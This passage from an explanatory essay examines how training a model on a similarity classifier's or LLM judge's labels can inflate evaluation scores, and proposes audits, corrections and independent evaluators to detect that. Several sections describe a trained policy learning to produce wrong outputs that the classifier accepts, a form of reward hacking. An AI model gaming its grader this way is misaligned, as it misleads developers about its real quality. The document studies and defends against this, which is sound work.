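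GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside judge, contradicted the classifier in both directions. It preferred LLaMA-2's pre-DPO explanations to those of a verifier-trained version in 69 of 100 comparisons, although the later version had a far higher entailment score. It preferred Qwen3's post-DPO explanations in 95 of 100, although Qwen3's entailment score had fallen in three of the five subjects. Bao and colleagues attribute the LLaMA-2 result to the judge's bias toward long answers. They may be right, but a developer who explains away every disagreement this way is relying on the classifier again. Bao and colleagues list circular evaluation as a limitation of their study.

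Whether the evaluation shares a source with the labels is a factual question, but the answer is not always obvious. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) points out that in working systems the training and test data often come from one labelling process. A high score may then show only that the model is consistent with that process. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a way to evaluate written reports, warns that two stages of a project can unintentionally use the same underlying model or similar prompts.

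### The same metric for tuning and evaluation

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect of a shared scorer without training anything. They took the 60 best entries to a 2024 search competition at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Both people and Umbrela, a program that uses a language model, had graded the documents for relevance. The researchers reordered each system's results by Umbrela's grades, then scored the new order once with those grades and once with the human ones.

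Umbrela's grades and the human assessors' grades ranked 8% of system pairs in opposite orders on the original results, and 18% after the re-ordering. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20 systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, but 0.68 to 0.72 by the human grades.

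The re-ordering had still improved the results according to the human grades. Dietz and colleagues therefore encourage developers to build such graders into their systems, and object only to using the same grader for evaluation. As in the filtering example, the inflated score accompanied a real gain, but it could no longer show the size of that gain or which of the best systems was ahead.

In machine translation, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when developers use the same or related metrics to tune a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct if the metric selects among finished outputs, as Umbrela did, and indirect if it influences the model's weights through the choice of training data or through preference training. Training with DPO or KTO on a classifier's labels is indirect, and Pombal and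 colleagues expect this to do less damage than direct interference.

For a test of direct interference, a 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a metric picked the one closest on average to the others. COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics. chrF counts shared character sequences. The results are for English into Chinese:

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
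|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each trained metric gave the best score to the translations it had chosen, and the other two scores fell. The drop in chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. Earlier studies found that people tend to prefer translations chosen this way. But a developer who reported only COMET could not tell how much of the gain was real.

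The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. In the other three translation directions, the trained metrics all agreed on whether the chosen translations were better, but Pombal and colleagues argue that this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the metrics learned from similar data and have similar architectures. When BLEURT chose the translations, COMET scores rose more than the change in chrF would normally predict, though less than when COMET chose them. Comparing COMET with human scores showed a similar distortion. A developer who labels outputs with one BERT-based classifier and evaluates with another, trained on the same ratings, should expect the same problem.

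The test of indirect interference gave milder results. The researchers trained three copies of a small model, each on 80,000 translation examples that a different metric had selected from a pool of 10 million, and a fourth copy on a random selection. They then used nine metrics to compare each of the three models with the random baseline. Of the 27 comparisons, 25 showed an improvement, so selecting data by metric probably helped. But on each of the three selecting metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest, so the scores could not show which metric had selected the best data. GREEN similarly favoured the chest X-ray models trained on its own labels.

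### When the judge is related to the training data

A judge can favour a policy even if it never scored the policy's training outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other on two benchmarks.

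The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own judge exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. The score is the mean of these two percentages. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

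With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen student showed the same pattern. Both large effects involve Gemini, so a relation between judge and writer does not always produce bias.

The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral student:

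| Relation between the judge and the writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had been fine-tuned on the judge's answers (same prompts as before) | 19.3% |
| The writer had been fine-tuned on the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong when the judge's answers were one step removed from the student's training data. Choosing a judge with a different name is therefore weak protection if one model learned from the other. A judge from an older series of the same family was much less affected.

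These figures come from students that imitated complete answers. The leakage score was lower, at 5.2%, when the student learned from preference labels. In that experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then had each judge choose between two sampled answers to each prompt, and trained the student on the choices with DPO. This figure is more relevant to a similarity classifier, which also affects the policy only through its labels. But if a developer first fine-tunes the policy on model-written references, as Shi and colleagues did, the policy also imitates complete answers, which causes more leakage.

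When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Yet a BERT classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the large models had evidently left traces of their style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%. Since small encoders can detect such traces, a similarity classifier could learn to reward them if its training data linked them with good answers.

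Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, and larger on tasks such as writing. A judge has little room for taste when checking a fact such as the date of a fire. The main experiment is weakened by comparing the judges with each other and not with people, so it shows that at least one judge in a pair is partial, but not which is closer to the truth.

PrefBERT may be an example of a related judge. Li and colleagues trained it partly on ratings from the Prometheus-preference collection, and later used GPT-4 to judge the policies trained with PrefBERT as the reward. If GPT-4 also produced those ratings, the reward and the evaluation had a common source. The researchers do not name the rater when they describe the data, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 produced them.

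Their human evaluation limits how much the answer matters. GPT-4 rated 70.7% of the PrefBERT-trained policy's answers at least 4, compared with 53.2% for the untrained model. In the blind human ratings, the figures were 51.0% and 37.8%. Since the human ratings also show a gain, of 13.2 points compared with 17.5 for GPT-4, a shared source could explain only part of the gain in GPT-4's ratings.

### A similarity score inside the human labels

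Labels written by people can also depend on the scorer. In *Déjà Vu at Scale*, Mughal, Fatima and Bilal (2026) built a program to find duplicate steps in software tests written in Gherkin, a notation close to ordinary English. To measure its accuracy, they followed a written rubric to label 1,020 pairs of steps as duplicates or not. Three of the rubric's rules for recognising a duplicate used the pair's cosine similarity or its edit distance (the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other).

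One of their detectors uses cosine similarity with a threshold of 0.82. Under the rubric, every duplicate had a cosine of at least 0.80. The detector found all of them, a recall of 100%, and its F1 was 0.906. (This F1 combines precision and recall, and is different from token F1, which compares words.) The detector scored well partly because the rubric used almost the same threshold to define the right answers.

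The researchers disclosed the problem and relabelled all the pairs with rules that did not use either score, such as replacing known synonyms and then comparing the words. The new labels differed from the old ones on 271 pairs, and the ranking of the detectors changed:

| Detector | F1, original rubric | F1, labels made without the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.906 | 0.772 |
| Edit distance | 0.862 | 0.822 |
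| Shared words | 0.761 | 0.979 |

Two common checks had missed the problem. The three labellers had agreed well on a sample (kappa 0.84), but they were all applying the same rubric. A threshold chosen on one part of the data also gave an F1 of 0.906 on another part, because the same rubric had produced the labels in both. Agreement between labellers and success on held-out data are good signs only if the labels are independent of the scorer.

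The new labels also favour some detectors. Some of their rules count shared words, so a simple detector that does the same reaches 0.979. The edit-distance detector may benefit a little for the same reason, since texts with the same words often have similar spelling. Mughal and colleagues call 0.822 their strongest honest result, but the experiment does not establish that edit distance is really better than cosine similarity. It does show that the choice of labels can change which detector scores highest.

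A developer could make the same mistake with an audit set by telling annotators to accept an output "if it is very similar to the reference" or letting them see the classifier's score. The audit would then partly measure how well the classifier agrees with itself.

### Retraining the classifier on its own labels

Some developers also retrain the classifier between rounds, using labels that an earlier version produced. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 outputs a score of 0.6, and the score is calibrated, so 60 of the outputs are good. With a threshold of 0.5, all 100 are labelled true. A new classifier that fits these labels perfectly would score all 100 at 1.0, even though 40 are bad. It would be more confident than the old classifier without any new information about which outputs are good.

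*GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a reward model that labels new data and then trains on those labels, and identifies the spread of errors from round to round as a main challenge. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's political bias, or its preference for its own outputs, grew over repeated cycles.

Retraining can also include a correction step. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), a reward model rescores its training data after each round and revises labels that differ strongly from its scores. The researchers assume that in these cases the label is more likely to be wrong than the model, but only after filtering has removed many of the errors. The corrections should help if the remaining errors are rare and unrelated, because the model would probably not have learned them. But if many wrong labels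 shared a feature, the model would have learned to favour that feature and might "correct" labels that were right.

Yet some closed training loops work. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a model that labelled examples after reasoning about them, then learned to give the same labels immediately. After five rounds, it came close to the performance of a model trained on the true labels. The model could improve this way because its labels were better when it reasoned first than when it answered immediately. A fixed similarity classifier runs the same way each time, so it can't produce better labels than its usual ones to learn from.

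*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that judges answers about images. The model's accuracy on outside benchmarks rose by about 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. Fresh preference data can also reverse the growth of a bias. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias grew quickly in the early rounds, but retraining the reward model had largely suppressed it by the fifth round, with some loss of quality.

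The loops that improved were circular in training but not in evaluation. Their developers could tell the models were improving because they had kept labels from outside the loop. If they had checked each new version only against its own labels, they would have seen high agreement whether or not the model was improving.

### Do human-written references break the circle?

The best reply to the argument is that a reference written by a person brings in information from outside the loop. The date "2 September 1666", for example, comes from historical records rather than from the policy or the classifier, and training cannot change it. If a policy used to answer "1667" and now gives the right date, its score rises because of a fact in the reference. On this view the loop is only partly closed, and a rise in the score is real but imperfect evidence of improvement.

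By contrast, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that when one language model evaluates another, both produce claims of the same kind, so the justification is "circular by construction" and a better judge cannot fix it. They call the general problem semantic laundering, in which a system treats a weakly supported claim as well supported only because it has passed through a trusted component, such as a tool or a judge.

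Their proof rests on three assumptions about how a system is built:

- It treats the outputs of the model and of its tools as interchangeable claims.
- It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is another language model.
- It lets claims generated by a language model influence which claims it accepts.

Suppose one model claims that a task is risky, and a second model, presented as a risk expert, agrees. A system of this kind records the second opinion as an observation and uses it to support the first, although nobody has looked at the task itself. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Romanchuk and Bondar say that it doesn't apply to every possible system.

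Under their definitions, a comparison with a human-written reference need not be circular. They count a step as adding justification if it introduces a new observation or a validated rule of inference. Looking up a date that someone took from historical records introduces an observation, and checking whether an output is identical to that date is a simple computation, which they also accept. The phrase "circular by construction" therefore fits a judge that works without references, or with references from a related model, much better than it fits an exact comparison with a human-written answer.

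A similarity classifier lies between those cases. It uses the observation in the reference, but it applies a rule that was learned from examples and that nobody has proved correct. In the worked example, the false acceptance rate could rise from 10% to 50% even if every reference were accurate and written by a historian. The reference would give the correct date for the start of the fire, but the classifier could still accept an output that gives a different date.

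The references also do not cover everything that matters in an output. If the policy learns to add confident details, like the false location in output E, a good reference for the date does not prevent this.

Human references can also be less independent than they seem. If the training and test references come from one dataset, they may share outdated facts, such as Cleveland being the largest city in Ohio, and a policy that learns these mistakes will score well on the test. Dietz and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call "predictable secrets". Evaluators often protect an evaluation by relying on information that only the human judges have, but this fails if a language model can guess the information. The developer wants the model to guess a date correctly, but a model that guesses which points an annotator usually mentions, or the style in which references are written, can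 raise the score of an open-ended answer without making it more useful.

The reply shows that such a score carries some information, so Romanchuk and Bondar's conclusion is too strong for this procedure. It does not refute the four-step argument, whose conclusion is only that a higher score is not enough by itself. The score's usefulness depends on how much of the reference's information reaches the label. Most of it does when the answers are short, the human references are accurate, and the classifier reliably detects wrong dates and names. If long answers are compared with references from a related model, a rise in the score could come largely from shared style, and a developer would need other evidence to tell.

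## Checking the labels against independent evidence

A developer can address two of the three premises of the circularity argument. Human audits and independent evaluators address the premise that the evaluation shares a source with the labels. Changing how the data is labelled weakens the premise that the labels depend on the classifier and the references. The third premise, that training makes the policy produce more of what the classifier accepts, has to stay because it describes the purpose of the procedure.

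### Auditing before and after training

A human audit separates the evaluation from the labels most completely, because people can look up the facts without using the classifier or the references. The audit should cover outputs from before and after training, on prompts not used in training. An audit done only before training cannot detect a later rise in the false acceptance rate.

Annotators should not see the classifier's scores. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's verdict first tended to agree with it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biased annotators towards it. The developer should also shuffle the old and new outputs together so that annotators don't know which policy produced each one.

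Feng and colleagues used this approach to audit FactForm, the grader that accepts answers that match the reference and checks the others against facts. They scored 998 answers and sealed the scores before labelling began. They then labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm's verdict differed from that of at least one of three language-model judges, and 233 drawn at random from the other 831. To restore the original proportions, they weighted each of the 233 by about 3.6 (831/233). Two annotators worked independently, seeing only the question and answer (kappa 0.74), and a third settled their 44 disagreements.

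A developer who needs to set a threshold can oversample near it in the same way. Suppose 1,600 of 8,000 outputs score close to the threshold, and people label 200 of these and 200 of the remaining 6,400. They find 60 wrong labels in the first group and 14 in the second. The raw error rate is 74 of 400, or 18.5%, but each label in the first group stands for 8 outputs and each in the second for 32. The weighted rate is

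(60 × 8 + 14 × 32) / 8,000 = 11.6%.

Oversampling narrows the margin of error for the error rate near the threshold from ±10 percentage points to ±6, but it does not make this overall figure more precise than 400 random labels would. The second group is still necessary because an output like "3 September 1666" can score 0.99.

The margin of error for an error rate e measured on n labels is roughly

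1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n),

so 200 labels and an error rate of 10% give ±4 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Only labels of the relevant kind count, too. If 80% of the policy's outputs are good, 200 labels include just 40 bad outputs, and a false acceptance rate of 10% has a margin of ±9 points. A policy that improves therefore makes its remaining false acceptances more expensive to measure.

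### Correcting the classifier's score

With both error rates known, a developer can work back from o, the observed share of outputs labelled true, to q, the share that are good. In terms of the false acceptance rate ρ_FA and the false rejection rate ρ_FR, the equation from the circularity argument is

o = q(1 − ρ_FR) + (1 − q)ρ_FA.

Solving for q gives

q = (o − ρ_FA) / (1 − ρ_FA − ρ_FR).

The classifier labelled 62% of outputs in the first audit set true, so the formula gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, which is the correct share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

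The denominator is J, the factor by which random errors slow down training. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers, and a rate measured on very few labels can make the result meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one of the rates for a film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected values were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels. Its classifier, which decided whether pairs taken from different reviewers were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers redrew both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times and corrected the share each time. They note that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

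Training can break that assumption. In the earlier example where quality stayed at 50%, the share labelled true rose from 50% to 70% because the false acceptance rate rose from 10% to 50%. Reusing the old rates gives (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 = 75%, a false gain of 25 points. The new rates give (0.70 − 0.50)/0.40 = 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prove that a judge's error rates measured on one sample remain usable on another when only the share of good outputs changes. The proof assumes that the judge is as likely to pass a good output in one sample as in the other, and likewise for a bad output. That assumption can fail when a policy is trained on the classifier's labels, because the policy may learn to produce the bad outputs that the classifier passes.

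*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts with borrowed error rates can make the estimate much worse. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the same biology questions, and Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. With separate rates for each model, the interval included the actual difference but ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training, but the same formula applies to both cases.

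The correction also has to beat using the human labels directly. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, if the two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for the correction to do better, even with unlimited automatic labels. If both are 10%, the correction does better when between 17% and 83% of outputs are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

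### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure the classifier's net error, without estimating the two error rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. For a share of good outputs, the estimate is

classifier's share on the unaudited outputs − (classifier's share − human share on the audited outputs).

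If the classifier accepts 70% of the unaudited outputs, and 70% of the audited ones where people accept 50%, the estimate is 70% − 20% = 50%. With n audited outputs and N others, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (classifier label − human label)/n + variance of classifier label/N).

When N is large, the first term dominates, so the method helps if the classifier's errors vary less than quality does. The guarantee requires that both groups come from the same population and that nobody trained the classifier on the audited labels. An audit of the old policy therefore cannot correct the new policy's score here either. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use the same labels both to train the classifier and to correct it, which makes better use of the labels than setting some aside for training.

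A poor classifier can make the original estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the automatic information by a weight, which falls towards zero when the classifier is uninformative. The table gives the margins for 200 audited outputs and 9,800 others, when half the outputs are good:

| Classifier's error rates | Human labels alone | Original method | PPI++ |
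|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false acceptance, 10% false rejection | ±6.9 | ±4.5 | ±4.2 |
| 50% false acceptance, 10% false rejection | ±6.9 | ±7.1 | ±6.2 |

In the first row, the automatic labels are as useful as more than 300 additional human labels. In the second row, which matches the example of training without improvement, they are as useful as about 46. So the automatic labels replace the fewest human labels when the policy has learned to fool the classifier.

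PPI++ also did better than the other methods on Fiedler's biology questions, where it correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true lead of 4.8. When J is this low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better formula.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. A similarity classifier has the reference answer, so it may be better at judging answers than the policy is at producing them, but this advantage shrinks as the policy improves.

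### Is the second evaluator independent?

A second automatic evaluator costs far less than an audit, but it provides independent evidence only if its errors differ from the classifier's. As with related translation metrics, evaluators with different names may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company has stated any link. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, as did more accurate models, regardless of who made them.

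Adding more evaluators helps less than their number suggests. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence entails another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges should all have missed fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings, but that doesn't make the judges more independent of one another.

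*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for product data, where 21 judge configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The panel still beat each of its members, while Kohli's panel barely matched its best judge on one dataset and did worse on two others.

For two evaluators, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

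p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two evaluators each have a 20% error rate, the probability that both are wrong is 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when the errors have a correlation of 0.36. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that probability only to 8.2%, whereas halving the second evaluator's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 6.3%. The experiments showed a similar pattern. When the researchers read verdicts from the internal states of 15 models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the verdicts another way, this pairing slightly increased false agreement. A more accurate evaluator may therefore be a better choice than a less related one.

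A developer can use the audit set to measure how often the classifier and the second evaluator make the same errors. Suppose the set contains 100 bad outputs, and each evaluator accepts 20 of them. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 4 of the same outputs. If both accept 12, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5, and the second evaluator rejects only 8 of the 20 bad outputs that the classifier accepted. The developer should count these errors on outputs produced after training, because training selects for outputs that the classifier accepts.

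Comparing two evaluators without human labels can sometimes prove that they share an error, but it cannot rule out shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues give both evaluators a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both evaluators accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test does not detect their shared error. Evaluators trained to be consistent tend to fail this way.

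*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether dependence between models predicts biased judging. The audit compared 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. One measure recorded how often two models failed together beyond what question difficulty would predict, with more weight on easy questions. The other recorded how often they chose the same wrong option beyond what that option's general appeal would predict. Three of the models then judged answers to 1,000 law and business questions. The researchers measured over-endorsement as how far a judge's precision on one model's answers fell below its overall precision.

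Judges tended to over-endorse a model's answers more when they depended more on that model. The rank correlations were 0.508 and 0.520 for the two measures of dependence, and 0.441 and 0.457 on a set of mathematics problems. A plain correlation of errors barely predicted over-endorsement (0.063), so a developer who computes only that may miss the kind of dependence that does predict it. But the finding comes from only three judges and is sensitive to the weighting, since the first measure's correlation dropped to 0.289 when easy questions got no extra weight.

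Kuai and colleagues also used the measures to give less weight to the votes of dependent judges. Accuracy rose from 84.7% with a simple majority to 88.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%, so nearly all the gain came from giving more weight to the more accurate judges. Measuring dependence can help a developer spot a problem with an evaluator, but there is little evidence yet that it can make a panel more accurate.

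### Separate metrics in machine translation

Translation researchers often use an automatic metric to choose the best of many candidate translations, so they have needed fair ways to evaluate the result. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used the metric KIWI22 only to choose among up to 1,024 candidates. They evaluated the chosen translations with several other trained metrics and with two that count shared words or characters. For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages for each model size, both with one candidate and with 1,024 to choose from.

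The trained metrics showed small models overtaking larger ones, but the overlap metrics never did. Human ratings settled the disagreement in favour of the trained metrics. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rose from 45.7 to 62.2 points when KIWI22 selected its output from 1,024 candidates, which put it above a 14-billion-parameter model with one candidate (60.2).

For English to Icelandic, the overlap metrics were more reliable than the trained ones. The translations contained passages in irrelevant languages such as Chinese, yet the score of every trained metric kept rising with the number of candidates. The overlap scores fell for all but the largest model. Tan and colleagues had kept selection separate from evaluation, but the trained metrics still missed the same problem. A developer should include an evaluator of a different kind, and investigate disagreements between evaluators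 instead of averaging their scores.

Pombal and colleagues propose an adjustment that needs no new human labels. They train a model to predict one metric's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that were not tuned to that metric. For a tuned system, they then use the prediction in place of the real score. On a 2024 test set, the adjusted scores ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The same method could work for a similarity classifier, with the untrained policy's outputs as the training data. But the Icelandic case shows that an error stays in the prediction if the other metrics also reward it.

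### Changing how outputs get their labels

FactForm accepts clear matches with the reference and checks mismatches against retrieved facts, which makes its labels less dependent on incomplete references. On fresh answers, its balanced error (the average of its mean errors on correct and incorrect answers) was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best reference-only grader. Without retrieved facts, the error was still only 0.087, so much of the gain came from the structured form that the judge fills in. But when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the reference-only graders.

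A developer who uses a similarity classifier for the first step should set a high threshold for a "clear" match, because BEM often gave high scores to wrong answers in the same test. Checking 4,000 mismatches would cost about $14 at the researchers' price of a third of a cent each. The same note of facts can be reused for every output to a question. The researchers did not train a policy on the resulting labels, so their effect on training is unknown.

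Using separate references for training and evaluation would stop a shared mistake, such as "Cleveland" for Ohio's largest city, from counting as a success. The evaluation references have to come from a different source, since splitting one dataset at random leaves the same kinds of mistake in both halves. The case for separate references rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment comparing them with shared ones. Dietz and colleagues recommend a related safeguard, having a trusted body keep some test topics hidden, but they did not test it either. The main drawback of separate references is the work of writing or checking the second set.

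Writing the annotators' rubric without the classifier's score takes almost no extra work. The closest evidence for leaving the score out is the study of duplicate detection in Gherkin tests, where removing similarity scores from the rubric changed which detector came first. No direct test on preference labels supports it. Under a suitable rubric for the fire question, annotators would accept an output if it gives the correct day, month and year and adds nothing false. They would also look up anything they don't know, which the criterion "very similar to the reference" does not require.

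### A protocol for 10,000 outputs

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts with references and one output for each.

1. Hold out 2,000 prompts at random. Check their references against a source that the training references did not come from.
2. Write the rubric, choose a second evaluator and decide what result would count as an improvement. If a model checks facts during labelling, choose a different one as the evaluator.
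3. Score the other 8,000 outputs. Have people label 400 of them without seeing the scores, half from near the provisional threshold. Weight these labels, and set the final threshold by the cost rule.
4. Label clear matches true, send the rest to the fact check and discard those it can't settle. Train the policy on the labels.
5. Have the trained policy answer the 2,000 held-out prompts. On 400 of these prompts, chosen at random, have people label both the old and the new output in shuffled order.
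6. Run the classifier and the second evaluator on all the held-out outputs, old and new.

This takes 1,200 human labels. Having a second annotator label 200 of the items brings the total to 1,400 judgements, which would cost about $1,800 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 each.

Suppose people judge 200 of the 400 old outputs and 236 of the 400 new ones to be good. The classifier's false rejection rate is 10% on both sets, but its false acceptance rate is 10% on the old outputs and 30% on the new ones. On the 1,600 held-out prompts that nobody audited, it accepts 51% of the old outputs and 66% of the new ones.

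| Estimate of good outputs | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score, uncorrected | 51% | 66% | +15 |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 51% | 70% | +19 |
| Corrected with each policy's own error rates | 51% | 60% | +9 |
| Human labels alone | 50% | 59% | +9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 51% | 60% | +9 |

The policy has improved, but by much less than the rise in the classifier's score, and correcting with the old error rates makes the overestimate worse. Having people label both policies' outputs for the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. If 68 prompts went from a bad output to a good one and 32 went the other way, the gain is 9 points with a margin of ±4.8. With different prompts for the two policies, the margin would be ±6.9. The automatic labels add little precision here, narrowing the margin from ±4.9 to ±4.0 for the old policy and only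 from ±4.8 to ±4.7 for the new one.

The developer should report the uncorrected scores beside the human ones, with both error rates before and after training and an interval for each. The report should also give the number of human labels and list the models, datasets and references that the labelling and the evaluation share. For the second evaluator, it should give the number of the classifier's false acceptances on the new outputs that the evaluator also accepted. In the example, an evaluator that accepted 40 of the 49 would provide little independent evidence.

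The report should also include the length and format of the answers, because a rise in false acceptances often has a visible cause. If most of the 49 false acceptances are long answers, the developer can add long wrong answers to the classifier's training data before the next round. That round will need new human labels, and preferably new held-out prompts, because the developer will have used these results to change the system.
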